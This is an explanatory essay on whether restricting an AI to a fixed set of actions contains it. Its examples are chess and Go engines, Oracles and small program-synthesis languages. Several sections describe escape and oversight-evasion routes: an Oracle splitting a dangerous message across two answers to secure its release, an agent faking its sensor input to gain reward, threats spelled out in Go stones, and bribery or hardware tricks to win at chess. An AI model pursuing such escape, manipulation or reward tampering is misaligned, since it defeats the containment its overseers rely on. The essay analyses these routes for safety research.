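# Fixed search spaces as a limit on what AI systems can do, and how the limit weakens as the spaces widen

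## The argument that a fixed search space contains a system

Many artificial intelligence programs work by search. They generate candidates, score them, and return or carry out the best one they found. A chess engine searches among moves, and a scheduling program searches among timetables. The designer decides in advance what counts as a candidate, and the program can return nothing else. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, chooses only among legal moves, so it cannot respond to a bad position by doing something outside the game.

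Some people argue that if a system can only pick from a list its designers drew up, the list contains the system however skilled it becomes, so nobody needs to know much about its goals or inner workings. Most safety measures look weaker as the system gets cleverer, but this one seems not to. The argument conflates two claims. The output guarantee is that whatever the search returns is a member of the search space, which is true by definition. The effect guarantee is that everything the search leads to falls within a set of acceptable outcomes, and someone has to show this for each system.

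### Search and its parts

A dinner host has six guests and a bench with six places. The guests can sit in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 different orders. These orders are the search space, the set of all candidates the search can generate. The host scores each order, for example by giving one point for every pair of neighbours who like each other. That procedure is the scoring function. The interpreter is whatever carries out a candidate. Here it is the host, who puts out the name cards. For a computer program, it may be a rules engine, a language runtime, a circuit or an operating system.

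However long the host works at the problem, the answer will be a seating order, never a decision to serve the fish first or move the dinner to Thursday. The host can still choose a seating order that ruins the evening.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describe most optimisation as choosing an input from a space so that it scores highly on a given function. The description also fits systems that act over many steps, where the search space at a single step is called the action space. Actions need not be physical movements. *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) describes how, for a language model that uses software tools, an action may be a tool call, a database query or the retrieval of a document.

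### The output guarantee

Let A be the search space, finite for simplicity, and let f be the scoring function. A perfect search returns

x = arg max f(a), taken over all a in A,

where "arg max" means the element at which f is highest. Then x is in A. There is no more to the proof than the definition, because arg max picks out an element of A and of nothing else.

The search returns a member of A regardless of the quality of f or the strength of the search. This holds even if f is full of mistakes or rewards disaster. A program that stops after ten candidates returns a poor member of A, and one with unlimited computing power returns the best member.

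Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately use this limit, which holds regardless of skill, to contain an AI system. They define an Oracle as an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it earns its highest possible reward by escaping confinement, and that at least one possible answer, labelled e, would lead its readers to let it out. An Oracle free to give any answer would give e. Their "low-bandwidth" design therefore restricts the Oracle to a list L of allowed answers, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no", which excludes anything that might lead to its release. The answer e would still earn the most reward, but the Oracle can't give it, however intelligent it is, because e is not on the list.

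The argument now depends only on the claim that L contains no dangerous answer, not on how intelligent the system is. That claim is not true by definition. For a longer list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter messages. This is sensible, but it relies on an estimate about human readers that could be wrong.

### The effect guarantee

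To describe effects, we need a description of the world as well as a list of candidates. Let S be the set of states the world can be in, and s₀ the starting state. A transition function T gives the state T(s, a) that follows when the system takes action a in state s. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the probabilistic form, in which T gives the probability of each possible next state, because the same action can have different results. What a state has to include depends on the system. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the paper suggests, it may be the positions of the dirt and obstacles in the house. For an agent that deals with the wider world, it may be useful to include the entire physical universe.

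The reachable set R contains every state that some sequence of permitted actions can produce from the starting state s₀. Building R starts with s₀ alone. Each round then adds every state that a single action from A can lead to from a state already in the set, until a round adds nothing new. If T is probabilistic, each round adds every state that such an action leads to with probability above zero. The effect guarantee is the claim that every state in R is also in G, the set of acceptable states.

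The effect guarantee does not follow from the output guarantee, which concerns only A and what the search returns from it, not T or G. If T, the way the world responds, changes while the actions, scores and search program stay the same, the output guarantee remains true but the effect guarantee can become false. Proving the effect guarantee therefore requires a separate premise about how the world responds.

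The scoring function does not establish that premise. *Greedy Is Enough*, for instance, assumes that only a few of a large number of available tools have more than a negligible effect on the reward, the number that measures success at the task. That may well be right about reward, but a tool that leaves the reward unchanged can still delete a file.

### A corridor of five cells

For example, a cleaning robot might work in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and has two actions, moving one cell left or one cell right. Cell 5 has a staircase that the robot falls down if it enters the cell, so the acceptable states are cells 1 to 4. If the robot plans two steps, the search space contains four plans.

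| Plan | Cells visited | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 3, 2, 1 | cell 1 |
| left, right | 3, 2, 3 | cell 3 |
| right, left | 3, 4, 3 | cell 3 |
| right, right | 3, 4, 5 | on the stairs |

All four plans use only permitted actions, so the output guarantee holds, but one of them ends on the stairs. A designer who tried each action once from the starting cell would have found nothing wrong, since a single step leads to cell 2 or cell 4 and both are fine.

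A more thorough search can make the robot either safer or less safe. Suppose the score counts the dust a plan picks up, and most of the dust lies to the right, some of it on the top stair. A crude search that draws one of the four plans at random makes the robot fall down the stairs one time in four, while a thorough search does so every time. If the score also takes off a hundred points for a fall, the thorough search never returns the fourth plan, but the random search still does one time in four. In that case, though, the scoring function is keeping the robot off the stairs, and the argument from the search space was supposed to work whatever the score.

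The designer can also repair the action space. Removing the action "right" shrinks the reachable set to cells 1, 2 and 3, which are all acceptable, but then cell 4 never gets cleaned. Removing "right" only in cell 4 makes the reachable set exactly cells 1 to 4. Both repairs give a guarantee about effects, but both depend on somebody knowing where the stairs are.

Checking such a repair is easy in a corridor because the table for T has only ten entries, one for each pair of a cell and an action. Those entries determine the reachable set for plans of any length, even though there are more than a million different plans of twenty steps. When the state has to cover a household or a computer network, the table is too large to write out in full, so the designer must reason about T from a simplified model of it.

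### Action-observation grounding

Reinforcement learning theory, which studies agents that learn to act so as to raise a numerical reward, has a formal version of the containment argument. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, arrive at it through the objection that a clever agent might create new ways of acting and sensing beyond those its designers gave it. The agent could use them to keep feeding its original sensors favorable input, collect the full reward, and do as it pleased everywhere else.

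Their reply concerns what the agent optimises over. A history is the record of everything the agent has done and observed so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the same textbook definition. If H is the set of histories and A is the set of the agent's original actions, every policy is a function from H to A. The agent searches over the set of these functions, a property Everitt and Hutter call action-observation grounding. If A contains no action for transmitting on a second antenna, a plan that includes "now transmit on the second antenna" is not a function from H to A, so the agent never evaluates it.

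This is the same output guarantee, but the candidates are complete policies instead of single moves. Every step of every policy, however far in the future, is a member of A. This matters for the containment argument because it means a planner can't get around the step-by-step restriction by looking further ahead.

In Everitt and Hutter's report, grounding holds by definition for idealised agents, mathematical objects that compute exact expected values over a set of policies. They call how to ensure grounding in a practical implementation "an important open question", and add that grounding may fail for some approximations. Their example is the evolved radio, a circuit that came from an automated design process and worked in a way its designers had not foreseen. They also note a related weakness of their method, which assumes that there is an objective fact about what the action and observation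 channels are. They warn that subtle errors may arise if the agent's notion of its channels differs from the designer's.

They acknowledge that even with perfect grounding, the original actions may be enough to interfere with the original sensors. Everitt and colleagues give a small example in the paper that replaced the 2018 report. An agent walks on a grid and can see only four nearby cells. It earns reward for diamonds that appear in a goal area and loses reward for rocks. Each visit to one special cell adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the highest observed reward by visiting that cell until every visible position shows a diamond, then walking to the goal area. It does this with ordinary steps on the grid, without opening a new channel.

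### Five conditions

If five conditions all hold, the output guarantee implies the effect guarantee. Each case in the following sections tests some of these conditions.

1. *Closed list.* Nothing that happens during the run can add to the search space or change it. The host's 720 seating orders stop being the whole list once guests may bring a friend.
2. *Faithful execution.* The interpreter does with each candidate only what the designer believes it does. If a wheel slips and one "right" carries the robot two cells, a single permitted step takes it from cell 3 to the stairs.
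3. *Harmless testing.* Scoring a candidate has no lasting effect of its own. A host who scores seating orders on paper meets the condition, and one who scores them by making the guests try the seats may not.
4. *Safe combinations.* Every sequence of permitted steps, and not only each single step, leads to an acceptable state.
5. *Contained use.* The people or programs that receive the output do not give it effects the designer left out of account. A seating order can start a quarrel at the office if a guest takes it home and reads it as a ranking.

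The safe combinations condition is the earlier formal statement that R lies inside G, with A and T taken as given. The remaining conditions concern whether the designer's A and T match the real ones. The true reachable set is larger than the calculated one if the action space grows during the run, the interpreter has side effects, a test alters the world before the search has returned anything, or a reader acts on the answer in a way that T omits.

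Armstrong and O'Rourke show how individually safe messages can combine into a harmful one, even when they come from Oracles, systems that only give answers. Suppose the designers are confident that none of the 32 possible five-bit messages can do harm. A user who needs one of 1,024 possible answers might then ask two Oracles for five bits each. There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs of messages, and checking the 32 messages one at a time does not check any of the pairs. If nobody can verify the first half before the second arrives, each Oracle can deliver half of a dangerous message. Their remedy is to verify and reward each Oracle's answer, and shut that Oracle down, before the next one starts. They also describe a way that contained use can fail. A forecast that a stock will rise can make itself true if investors read it and bid up the price.

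Theoretical work often assumes a closed list and harmless testing. Everitt and colleagues state that their results rely on well-defined action and observation channels, and on a reward function and a predictive model that affect the environment only through the agent's actions, so calculating a score changes nothing by itself. The 2018 report by Everitt and Hutter also lets an agent's actions alter its own policy, so that the next policy depends on the current policy, the state and the action. The altered policy is still a function from H to A, because the model permits no other kind. The agent can come to choose very differently, but never from a longer list. The mathematics does not guarantee this limit for a physical computer that modifies its own software.

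Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a list of actions is always well defined. They contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and has no well-defined input and output channels. One problem is that a large world may contain copies of the agent. If two robots run the same program on the same experiences, it is unclear whether one robot's decision counts as a movement of one robot or of both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) has since developed a mathematical theory of agents that model themselves as part of their world. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.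 The theory still takes actions and observations as its basic units, so it does not show how to draw up A for a physical machine.

A chess program is about as close to Alexei as a real machine gets. The rules of chess fix its list of moves and exactly what each move does to the board.

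## Chess and Go engines that choose only among legal moves

At the start of a chess game White has 20 legal moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights, and AlphaZero can return only one of these. To choose a move, the program uses a neural network that suggests moves, a tree search that looks ahead, and a rules engine that works out which moves are legal and what each does to the board. The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, but the rules engine doesn't learn, because DeepMind supplied the complete rules in advance.

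### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The network receives the position as a stack of 119 grids, each with one number for every square of the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what the grids record: where each kind of piece stands now and stood in the previous seven positions, how often positions have repeated, whose turn it is, the castling rights and the move counts. The grids contain no information about who the opponent is.

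The network returns an estimate of the game's result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win, and a probability for every slot on a fixed list of moves. Each slot combines one of 64 starting squares with one of 73 ways of moving, which makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 slots. Of the 73 ways of moving, 56 cover straight and diagonal lines (one to seven squares in eight directions), 8 cover knight jumps, and 9 cover a pawn that reaches the last rank and becomes a knight, bishop or rook instead of a queen. For instance, the slot for moving the king's pawn two squares forward combines e2 with "two squares north".

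Only 1,858 of the 4,672 slots describe a move that some piece could ever make. A knight in the corner, for example, has two jumps, and its other six slots point off the board. The rules engine identifies the slots that are legal in the current position. The program then sets the probability of every other slot to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. If the network put 0.30 on one legal move, 0.20 on another and 0.50 on illegal moves, the two legal moves would end up with 0.60 and 0.40.

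The search then tries moves out on an imaginary board. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At every position on the way, it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that chose a, P(a) is the network's probability for a, n(a) is the number of times the search has chosen a, and N is the total for all moves in that position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives this rule for a successor program that kept AlphaZero's constants. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly.

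Suppose the search has made 100 choices in some position. It chose move A 79 times, with an average result of 0.55, and the network gave A a probability of 0.40. A's total is 0.55 + 0.063 = 0.613. It chose move B 19 times, with an average result of 0.50, and the network gave B a probability of 0.20. B's total is 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625. Although A has done better so far, the search tries B next because it has explored B less.

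The rules engine calculates the position that follows each move, checks whether the game has ended, and supplies the legal moves at every position in the search tree. The search therefore never considers an illegal move, even twenty moves deep. In training, the program runs 800 simulations and then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search chose it. In match play, it plays the move the search chose most often.

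With more computing power, the search runs more simulations and plays better chess. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million in the minute it had for each move, and lost no games. But whether the search runs 800 simulations or millions, it chooses White's first move from the same 20. Training doesn't add legal moves either. Over 44 million games of self-play, it changed the network's probabilities and estimates, but not the code that supplies the legal moves.

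An engine that chooses only from a list of legal moves can still choose a losing one. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) stress that superhuman play need not be perfect, and study the difference between the two in games such as Connect Four, where an exact solution shows which moves are best.

### MuZero and the check at the root

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game instead of a rules engine. The model has three functions. The first turns the board into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and produces the next hidden state. The third predicts move probabilities and an expected result from a hidden state. Training does not require a hidden state to correspond to a real position, yet MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess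 and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it at Go.

MuZero still applies the list of legal moves at the root of the tree, which is the actual position on the board, because the game environment supplies the list there. Deeper in the tree it excludes no moves. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this works because the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, since no rules engine stops it. MuZero may therefore evaluate a line in which a bishop jumps over a pawn, or in which play continues after checkmate. Such a line can distort its ranking of the legal moves, but the check at the root still ensures that the move it returns is legal.

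The legality check at the root can't be left to the network. MuZero's own list of chess moves contains every legal move and some illegal ones, much like AlphaZero's 4,672 slots. Without the check, MuZero would probably still play legally most of the time, but only because of its training. The only guarantee would be that its move came from the longer list.

A learned model can also limit how much a longer search helps. In Go, MuZero's learned model performed about as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator when both had 10 seconds per move, even though MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. But in Atari games, MuZero's play stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate there.

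### Threats spelled out in stones

A legal move can still have an effect outside the game. Spies, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, asks in *AI Safety, Anthropomorphizing, and Action Spaces* why AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, never arranges its stones into death threats to frighten its opponent into resigning. Each stone in the message would be a legal move. An empty Go board offers 361 points and the option to pass, so a single move can carry log₂ 362, or about 8.5 bits, compared with five bits per message in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. Even as the board fills up, a hundred moves can carry roughly 800 bits, or about a hundred characters of ordinary text, to a reader who knows the code.

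Spies argues that AlphaGo doesn't threaten people because its model of the game contains no human psychology. It does not represent an opponent who cares about staying alive as well as about winning. He rejects the explanation that AlphaGo is too stupid, since unlimited computing power wouldn't make it start threatening people. He also rejects the explanation that the board is too coarse to spell out words, since training on a much larger board wouldn't change its behavior either.

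The list of legal moves limits what the program can do, and its world model limits which consequences it can consider when choosing a move. The search scores a move by the consequences the model predicts, so a consequence missing from the model does not affect the score. AlphaGo's model represents stones that spell out a threat only as badly placed stones. A stronger search would avoid them more reliably, because they lose games.

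Only the action list gives a guarantee by definition. The limited model keeps the search from trying to frighten opponents, but a crushing move that AlphaGo plays for other reasons may well unsettle the person across the board. The model's limits also depend on what the program learned from, which its designers may not fully know.

The replies to Spies concentrate on training. One commenter attributes AlphaGo's good behaviour mainly to its training on self-play and the moves of strong human players, which gave it very little to build a model of people from. The same commenter expects that a version trained against a very accurate simulation of a human would learn intimidation reasonably well, especially if the simulated humans did not learn in response, because a trick that worked once would keep working. Both versions would choose from the same 361 points and a pass, so only the limited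 model of people keeps today's Go programs from intimidating anyone.

Another commenter points out that AlphaGo has no knowledge of language, and compares it to someone trying to threaten aliens whose language they have never encountered. The commenter also proposes adding a cheat to the game, so that a player who spells "I WIN" in stones wins at once, and seeing which training methods discover it. Intermediate steps would matter, because a search that starts from ordinary Go gets no reward for spelling half a word. Nobody in the discussion reports running this test, so the claim about simulated humans remains a plausible prediction.

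Spies extends his answer to a superintelligent stock-market adviser that can send requests to Wikipedia. He guesses that its model would not represent any exploitable faults in web software, even if such faults existed and its requests could reach them. His argument is weaker here than for Go, because an encyclopedia has articles on how people react to threats and how computers fail, while a record of Go moves has no information about either.

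The same disagreement appears in the discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post which argues that a chess program is not really trying to win because, for example, it doesn't bait weaker opponents into mistakes or protest when an opponent makes an illegal move. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, replied that chess programs are safe, whether or not they have goals, because they have so few possible outputs that someone can generate them all in advance and check whether any is liable to kill everyone. The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training environment matters more than the number of outputs.

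The fixed list of moves and the narrow training protect against different harms. No chess move can kill everyone, and checking the 4,672 move slots is enough to establish that. But checking moves one at a time cannot find a threat spelled out in fifty Go stones, because no single stone is a threat. Narrow training protects against that kind of harm because it teaches the engine nothing about people or computers. A language model that plays chess lacks this protection, since it has learned about both from text.

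### Whether AlphaZero could become a general agent

A narrow model would offer little lasting protection if a program could outgrow it. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that AlphaZero could not turn itself into a general agent, one that can act in many different contexts. Their reason is that an agent can acquire new beliefs by learning, but new desires must come from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

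They also argue that a general agent needs "productive" desires, which can direct its behaviour across many contexts. An agent with only unproductive desires cannot derive productive ones from them, so a non-general agent cannot become general through self-improvement alone, however skilled it becomes at its original task.

Training changes AlphaZero's move probabilities and estimated results, which correspond to beliefs. It never changes AlphaZero's goal, the score at the end of the game, which the rules fix at −1, 0 or +1. AlphaZero's wider range of games also came from people. Silver and colleagues used one architecture for chess, shogi and Go, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls surprising, but they trained a separate copy for each game and wrote a separate list of moves for each. The chess copy cannot use the shogi list, which has 9 × 9 × 139 = 11,259 slots.

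The step from narrow to productive desires is the most open to challenge. Jebari and Lundborg allow an agent to derive new desires from old ones, so a desire to win at chess could lead to a desire for more computing power, which is useful in almost any context. An agent would make that connection only if it knew that computers exist and that it runs on one. AlphaZero's model contains neither fact, so their conclusion about AlphaZero stands. The argument is much less reassuring for a program with the same narrow desire but a broad model of the world.

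Jebari and Lundborg leave open that people could build general agents on purpose, and they note that they have examined only one of several routes to superintelligent AI. Their argument is a reason not to expect a chess program to change character suddenly, but it doesn't limit what the designers of the next program may decide to build.

### Logical chess and real chess

All these arguments assume that the game is closed off from the outside world. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), an article on the reference site Arbital, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't foresee the program's moves but can be confident that it won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, which is true of the program on the board but not in the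 room around it.

A domain is "rich" if its best strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search, and if what people know about its workings doesn't let them rule out particular outcomes. A "narrow" domain is the opposite. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates this with ways to win a real game of chess. A player could choose a move likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy the opponent, offer a bribe, use drugs or a gun, move the pieces while nobody is looking, pay off the referees, or tamper with the cameras to make the opponent appear to have cheated. The list ends with a machine making its own circuits act as a radio, and the possibility of some entirely different path.

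In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky contrasts real-world chess, which he considers a rich domain, with "logical" chess, which he does not. Logical chess is a thought experiment in which the whole universe consists of the board and two players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics. Bribery is impossible there because there is nothing to offer and nobody to pay.

AlphaZero is a physical machine in a rich domain, but it searches only within the logical game of chess. The items on the Arbital list therefore fail for different reasons.

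| Way to win | Can permitted moves do it? | Does the search count the benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Play a strong move | Yes | Yes |
| Play a move that suits this opponent's weaknesses | Yes | No |
| Annoy or frighten the opponent through the moves | Yes | No |
| Bribe the referee or move pieces unseen | No | No |
| Turn the computer's circuits into a radio | No, but running the program might | No |

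Arbital recommends assigning at least a one-in-three chance that any superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are as restricted as those of an oracle that deals only in what is provable in standard set theory. The figure makes the "almost all" in Arbital's general claim precise, but the article does not derive it from cases, so it is best read as a recommended degree of caution. The list makes the stronger point that the rules of chess describe only a small part of what happens when a computer plays it.

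The circuits at the end of the list matter even for noughts and crosses. A perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, so that person has nothing to fear on the board from a superior intelligence. The same Arbital article adds that this holds only while the machine cannot affect the world outside the game, and that every computer sits inside a very complicated world. For AlphaZero, such outside effects remain a bare possibility, because its search ranks hypothetical positions and does not select for stray electrical effects, which don't change the positions' scores.

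### The five conditions in a board-game engine

Chess and Go engines meet the closed list condition. The legal moves change from turn to turn, but a fixed procedure determines them from the position, and neither search nor training can change that procedure. A programmer could change it, but the result would be a new program.

Faithful execution holds because the interpreter only moves a piece, removes a captured one and passes the turn, and a person can check the result against the rulebook. An error in the code could still break this condition, as in a noughts-and-crosses contest, described in a later section, where a permitted move crashed the opposing program. Harmless testing also holds, because AlphaZero tries moves on a simulated board and MuZero tries them on hidden states. Thousands of simulated losses use some electricity but don't affect the real game.

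A short proof shows that any combination of legal moves is safe. The starting position is a chess position, and every legal move turns one chess position into another, so every sequence of legal moves ends in a chess position. The proof doesn't require inspecting the roughly 10⁴⁷ positions that *Learning to Play* gives for chess. It works because every position counts as acceptable, including lost ones. If the owner accepts only positions from which the engine can still avoid defeat, the proof no longer holds, because a serious blunder is a legal move that leads to an unacceptable position.

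These four arguments all describe logical chess, but contained use concerns the people around the board. A player who secretly receives an engine's moves during a tournament is cheating, even though the moves are legal. A Go program trained against simulated humans might make moves with effects that the designers never listed. Present engines come close to meeting the condition because their moves mean little outside the game and their models contain no people, but the rules of chess guarantee neither.

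## Small programming languages that can express only one kind of task

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that does what a user wants. Unlike in chess, a designer has to decide which candidates the search can consider, usually by choosing a small programming language for it to work in. Such a domain-specific language can express only operations of one kind, such as editing text in a table.

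Designers mostly adopt these languages to make the search for a program faster, and any limit on what the system can do is a by-product. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, calls them the most fundamental way to make searching for a program that fits a set of examples practical, because a general-purpose language such as Python offers far too many programs to try.

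### FlashFill

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes an Excel add-in that writes small text-editing programs. Microsoft later shipped the work as Flash Fill in Excel 2013. The user types the desired result for a row or two, and the system searches for a program that produces those results and runs it on the rest of the column. In one case from a help forum, the cells hold grocery descriptions such as "BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z", and the user wants only the quantity, "15Z". A program that fits takes everything from the first number to the end of the cell.

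Programs in this language can cut a piece out of a cell, insert fixed text, join pieces together, repeat a step along the cell, and choose between cases by checking for a pattern. Each program takes the text in a row's input cells and returns one piece of text. The language has no operation for opening a file, contacting a network or starting another program.

For each example, the search finds all the ways to build the output. If the user wants "(425)-706-7709" to become "425-706-7709", there are 2,048 ways to cut the 12 characters of the output into consecutive pieces, but only 78 possible pieces, counted by where they start and end. The algorithm finds every way to produce each piece, either by copying from the input or by inserting fixed text, and stores them in a graph where each route from start to finish is a complete program. With several examples, it keeps the programs that their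 graphs have in common. If no single program fits every example, it sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that tells the groups apart. On more than 100 test problems, this took less than 0.1 seconds on average.

Gulwani found several tasks that this restricted language cannot express, such as turning a date into a day of the week, which requires knowledge of the calendar. The language also has no arithmetic.

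A program in the language can also fit the examples for the wrong reason. One colleague wanted to count visits only to web pages in a folder named "pictures". The system found a program that kept the count if the address contained at least six slashes, which happened to be true of all the picture pages in his data and none of the others. The program would have made mistakes on a differently organised website, but its output would still have been text in a column.

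Two other colleagues used that text to do things the language could not do by itself. One used the add-in to write more than 200 lines of program code, one for each country's dialing code, then pasted them into a larger program, which compiled. Another got around the lack of arithmetic by turning "Alpha 10 Beta 20 Charlie 30 Delta" into "10+20+30". Once the user formats the column as numbers, Excel works out the sum. Programs in the language can return only text, but the language can't limit how that text is used, because other software may treat it as code or as a formula.

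### Counting the programs in a tiny language

A much smaller language makes it possible to count the programs. Its expressions are

- x, the text in the cell;
- Upper(e), which puts the text e in capitals;
- Left(e, k), which keeps the first k characters of e, where k is 1, 2 or 3;
- Concat(e, e′), which joins two texts.

The depth of an expression is the number of operations nested inside one another, so x has depth 0 and Upper(x) has depth 1. Let N(d) be the number of expressions with depth at most d. An expression with depth at most d + 1 is either x itself, or Upper applied to one of the N(d) shallower expressions, or one of three versions of Left applied to one of them, or Concat applied to an ordered pair of them. Therefore

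N(d+1) = 1 + N(d) + 3N(d) + N(d)² = 1 + 4N(d) + N(d)².

Starting from N(0) = 1, this gives 6, 61 and 3,966 for the next three depths.

Suppose the cell contains "ada lovelace" and the user wants "ADA". The six expressions up to depth 1 give the original text, the text in capitals, "a", "ad", "ada" and the text twice, so none of them works. At depth 2 the search finds Upper(Left(x, 3)), which takes the first three letters and capitalises them. The only other expression among the 61 that works is Left(Upper(x), 3).

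No program in this language can do anything except produce text, and this is easy to prove. The input x is text, and every operation does nothing but turn text into text, so the same holds for any combination of operations at any depth. The chess proof in the previous section had the same form, with positions in place of text. The proof here doesn't cover how long a program runs. In FlashFill's larger language, for example, a loop repeats until its body has no valid result. A loop that only inserts fixed text never reaches that point, so, as the loop is defined, it would run forever without a time limit.

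The language could gain one more operation, Run(e), which passes the text e to the operating system as a command and returns the reply. The formula would become N(d+1) = 1 + 5N(d) + N(d)², and the number of programs up to depth 2 would rise only from 61 to 85. The output guarantee would still hold, since the search would still return an expression in the language. But the effect guarantee would be lost, because Run(x) would execute any command in the cell, including one that deletes a folder.

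The search can do damage before it returns anything, because it tests each candidate by running it on the example. A search that starts with the shortest programs tries Run(x) before Upper(Left(x, 3)), so a user who only wants three capital letters could lose a folder. With "ada lovelace" in the cell, the operating system would probably just report an unknown command, but that depends on the cell's contents, not on the design of the language.

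Adding a harmless operation, Lower(e), which puts text in small letters, increases the number of programs by exactly as much as adding Run does.

| Language | Depth 0 | Up to depth 1 | Up to depth 2 | Up to depth 3 | Can a program delete a file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 6 | 61 | 3,966 | No |
| With Lower(e) | 1 | 7 | 85 | 7,651 | No |
| With Run(e) | 1 | 7 | 85 | 7,651 | Yes |

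The size of a search space therefore does not show whether the space is safe. None of the original language's 15,745,021 programs up to depth 4 can delete a file, but when Run is added, one of the first seven programs can. A designer who wants the effect guarantee has to check what each operation does.

### DreamCoder and languages that grow

Some systems add operations to their own language as they learn, which seems to break the closed list condition. One example is DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which alternates between "wake" and "sleep" phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the sleep phases, it turns code that its solutions have in common into new operations, and trains a neural network to predict which operations a task will need. The network is trained on tasks that DreamCoder has solved and on new ones that DreamCoder creates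 by running random programs.

Each new operation is an abbreviation of old ones. In the tiny text language, if many solutions contain Upper(Left(e, 3)), the system might add Caps3(e) as a short name for it. The search would then find "ADA" at depth 1. But replacing Caps3 with its definition gives a program in the original language, so the new operation doesn't let the language express anything new.

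In one experiment on lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned an operation that filters a list. It used that operation to build one that finds the largest number, and used that in turn to build one that finds the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. Written with only the starting operations, it has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, with ten minutes for each, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

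The abbreviations greatly change which programs the search can find, even though the language can express only the same programs as before. This is harmless if every program in the language is safe, but not if the designer was relying on the dangerous ones being too long to find. For instance, if the robot in the five-cell corridor could abbreviate "right, right" as a single operation, it would gain no new abilities but would find the plan that ends on the stairs sooner.

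A language can be fully general in what it computes and still be limited in its effects. In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only a few basic list operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, along with general recursion, which lets a function call itself. In principle, these are enough to express any recursive function. After about five days on 64 processors, the system had solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and reinvented many of the standard tools for working with lists. Its programs still couldn't open a file or look up today's exchange rate, and learning by abbreviation could not add these abilities because no combination of list operations provides them.

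### AlphaTensor and exact checking

AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program built on AlphaZero, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for such methods into a single-player game.

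The game starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers, called a tensor, which records which products of entries belong in which entry of the answer. A move consists of three lists of small whole numbers, typically from −2 to 2. Two of the lists each specify a combination of entries from one of the matrices. These two combinations are multiplied together, and the remaining list specifies where the result goes in the answer. For 2 × 2 matrices, each list has four numbers, so with this range there are 5¹², or about 244 million, ways to fill in the three lists. After each move, the game subtracts the move's contribution from the tensor. If the player reaches a tensor of all zeros, the moves form a complete multiplication method, with one multiplication per move. The player loses one point per move, so shorter methods score better.

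Most of the interesting versions of the game offer more than a trillion moves at each step, compared with hundreds in Go. But every move describes a multiplication and a few additions, so having more moves doesn't allow a new kind of operation. The game also provides an exact check of correctness. If the tensor reaches zero, the method works for all matrices of that size and doesn't need to be tested on examples.

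AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications, where the best earlier method took 80. The proof that these methods are correct assumes exact arithmetic, but computers often round numbers, and Fawzi and colleagues did not optimise the methods to limit rounding errors.

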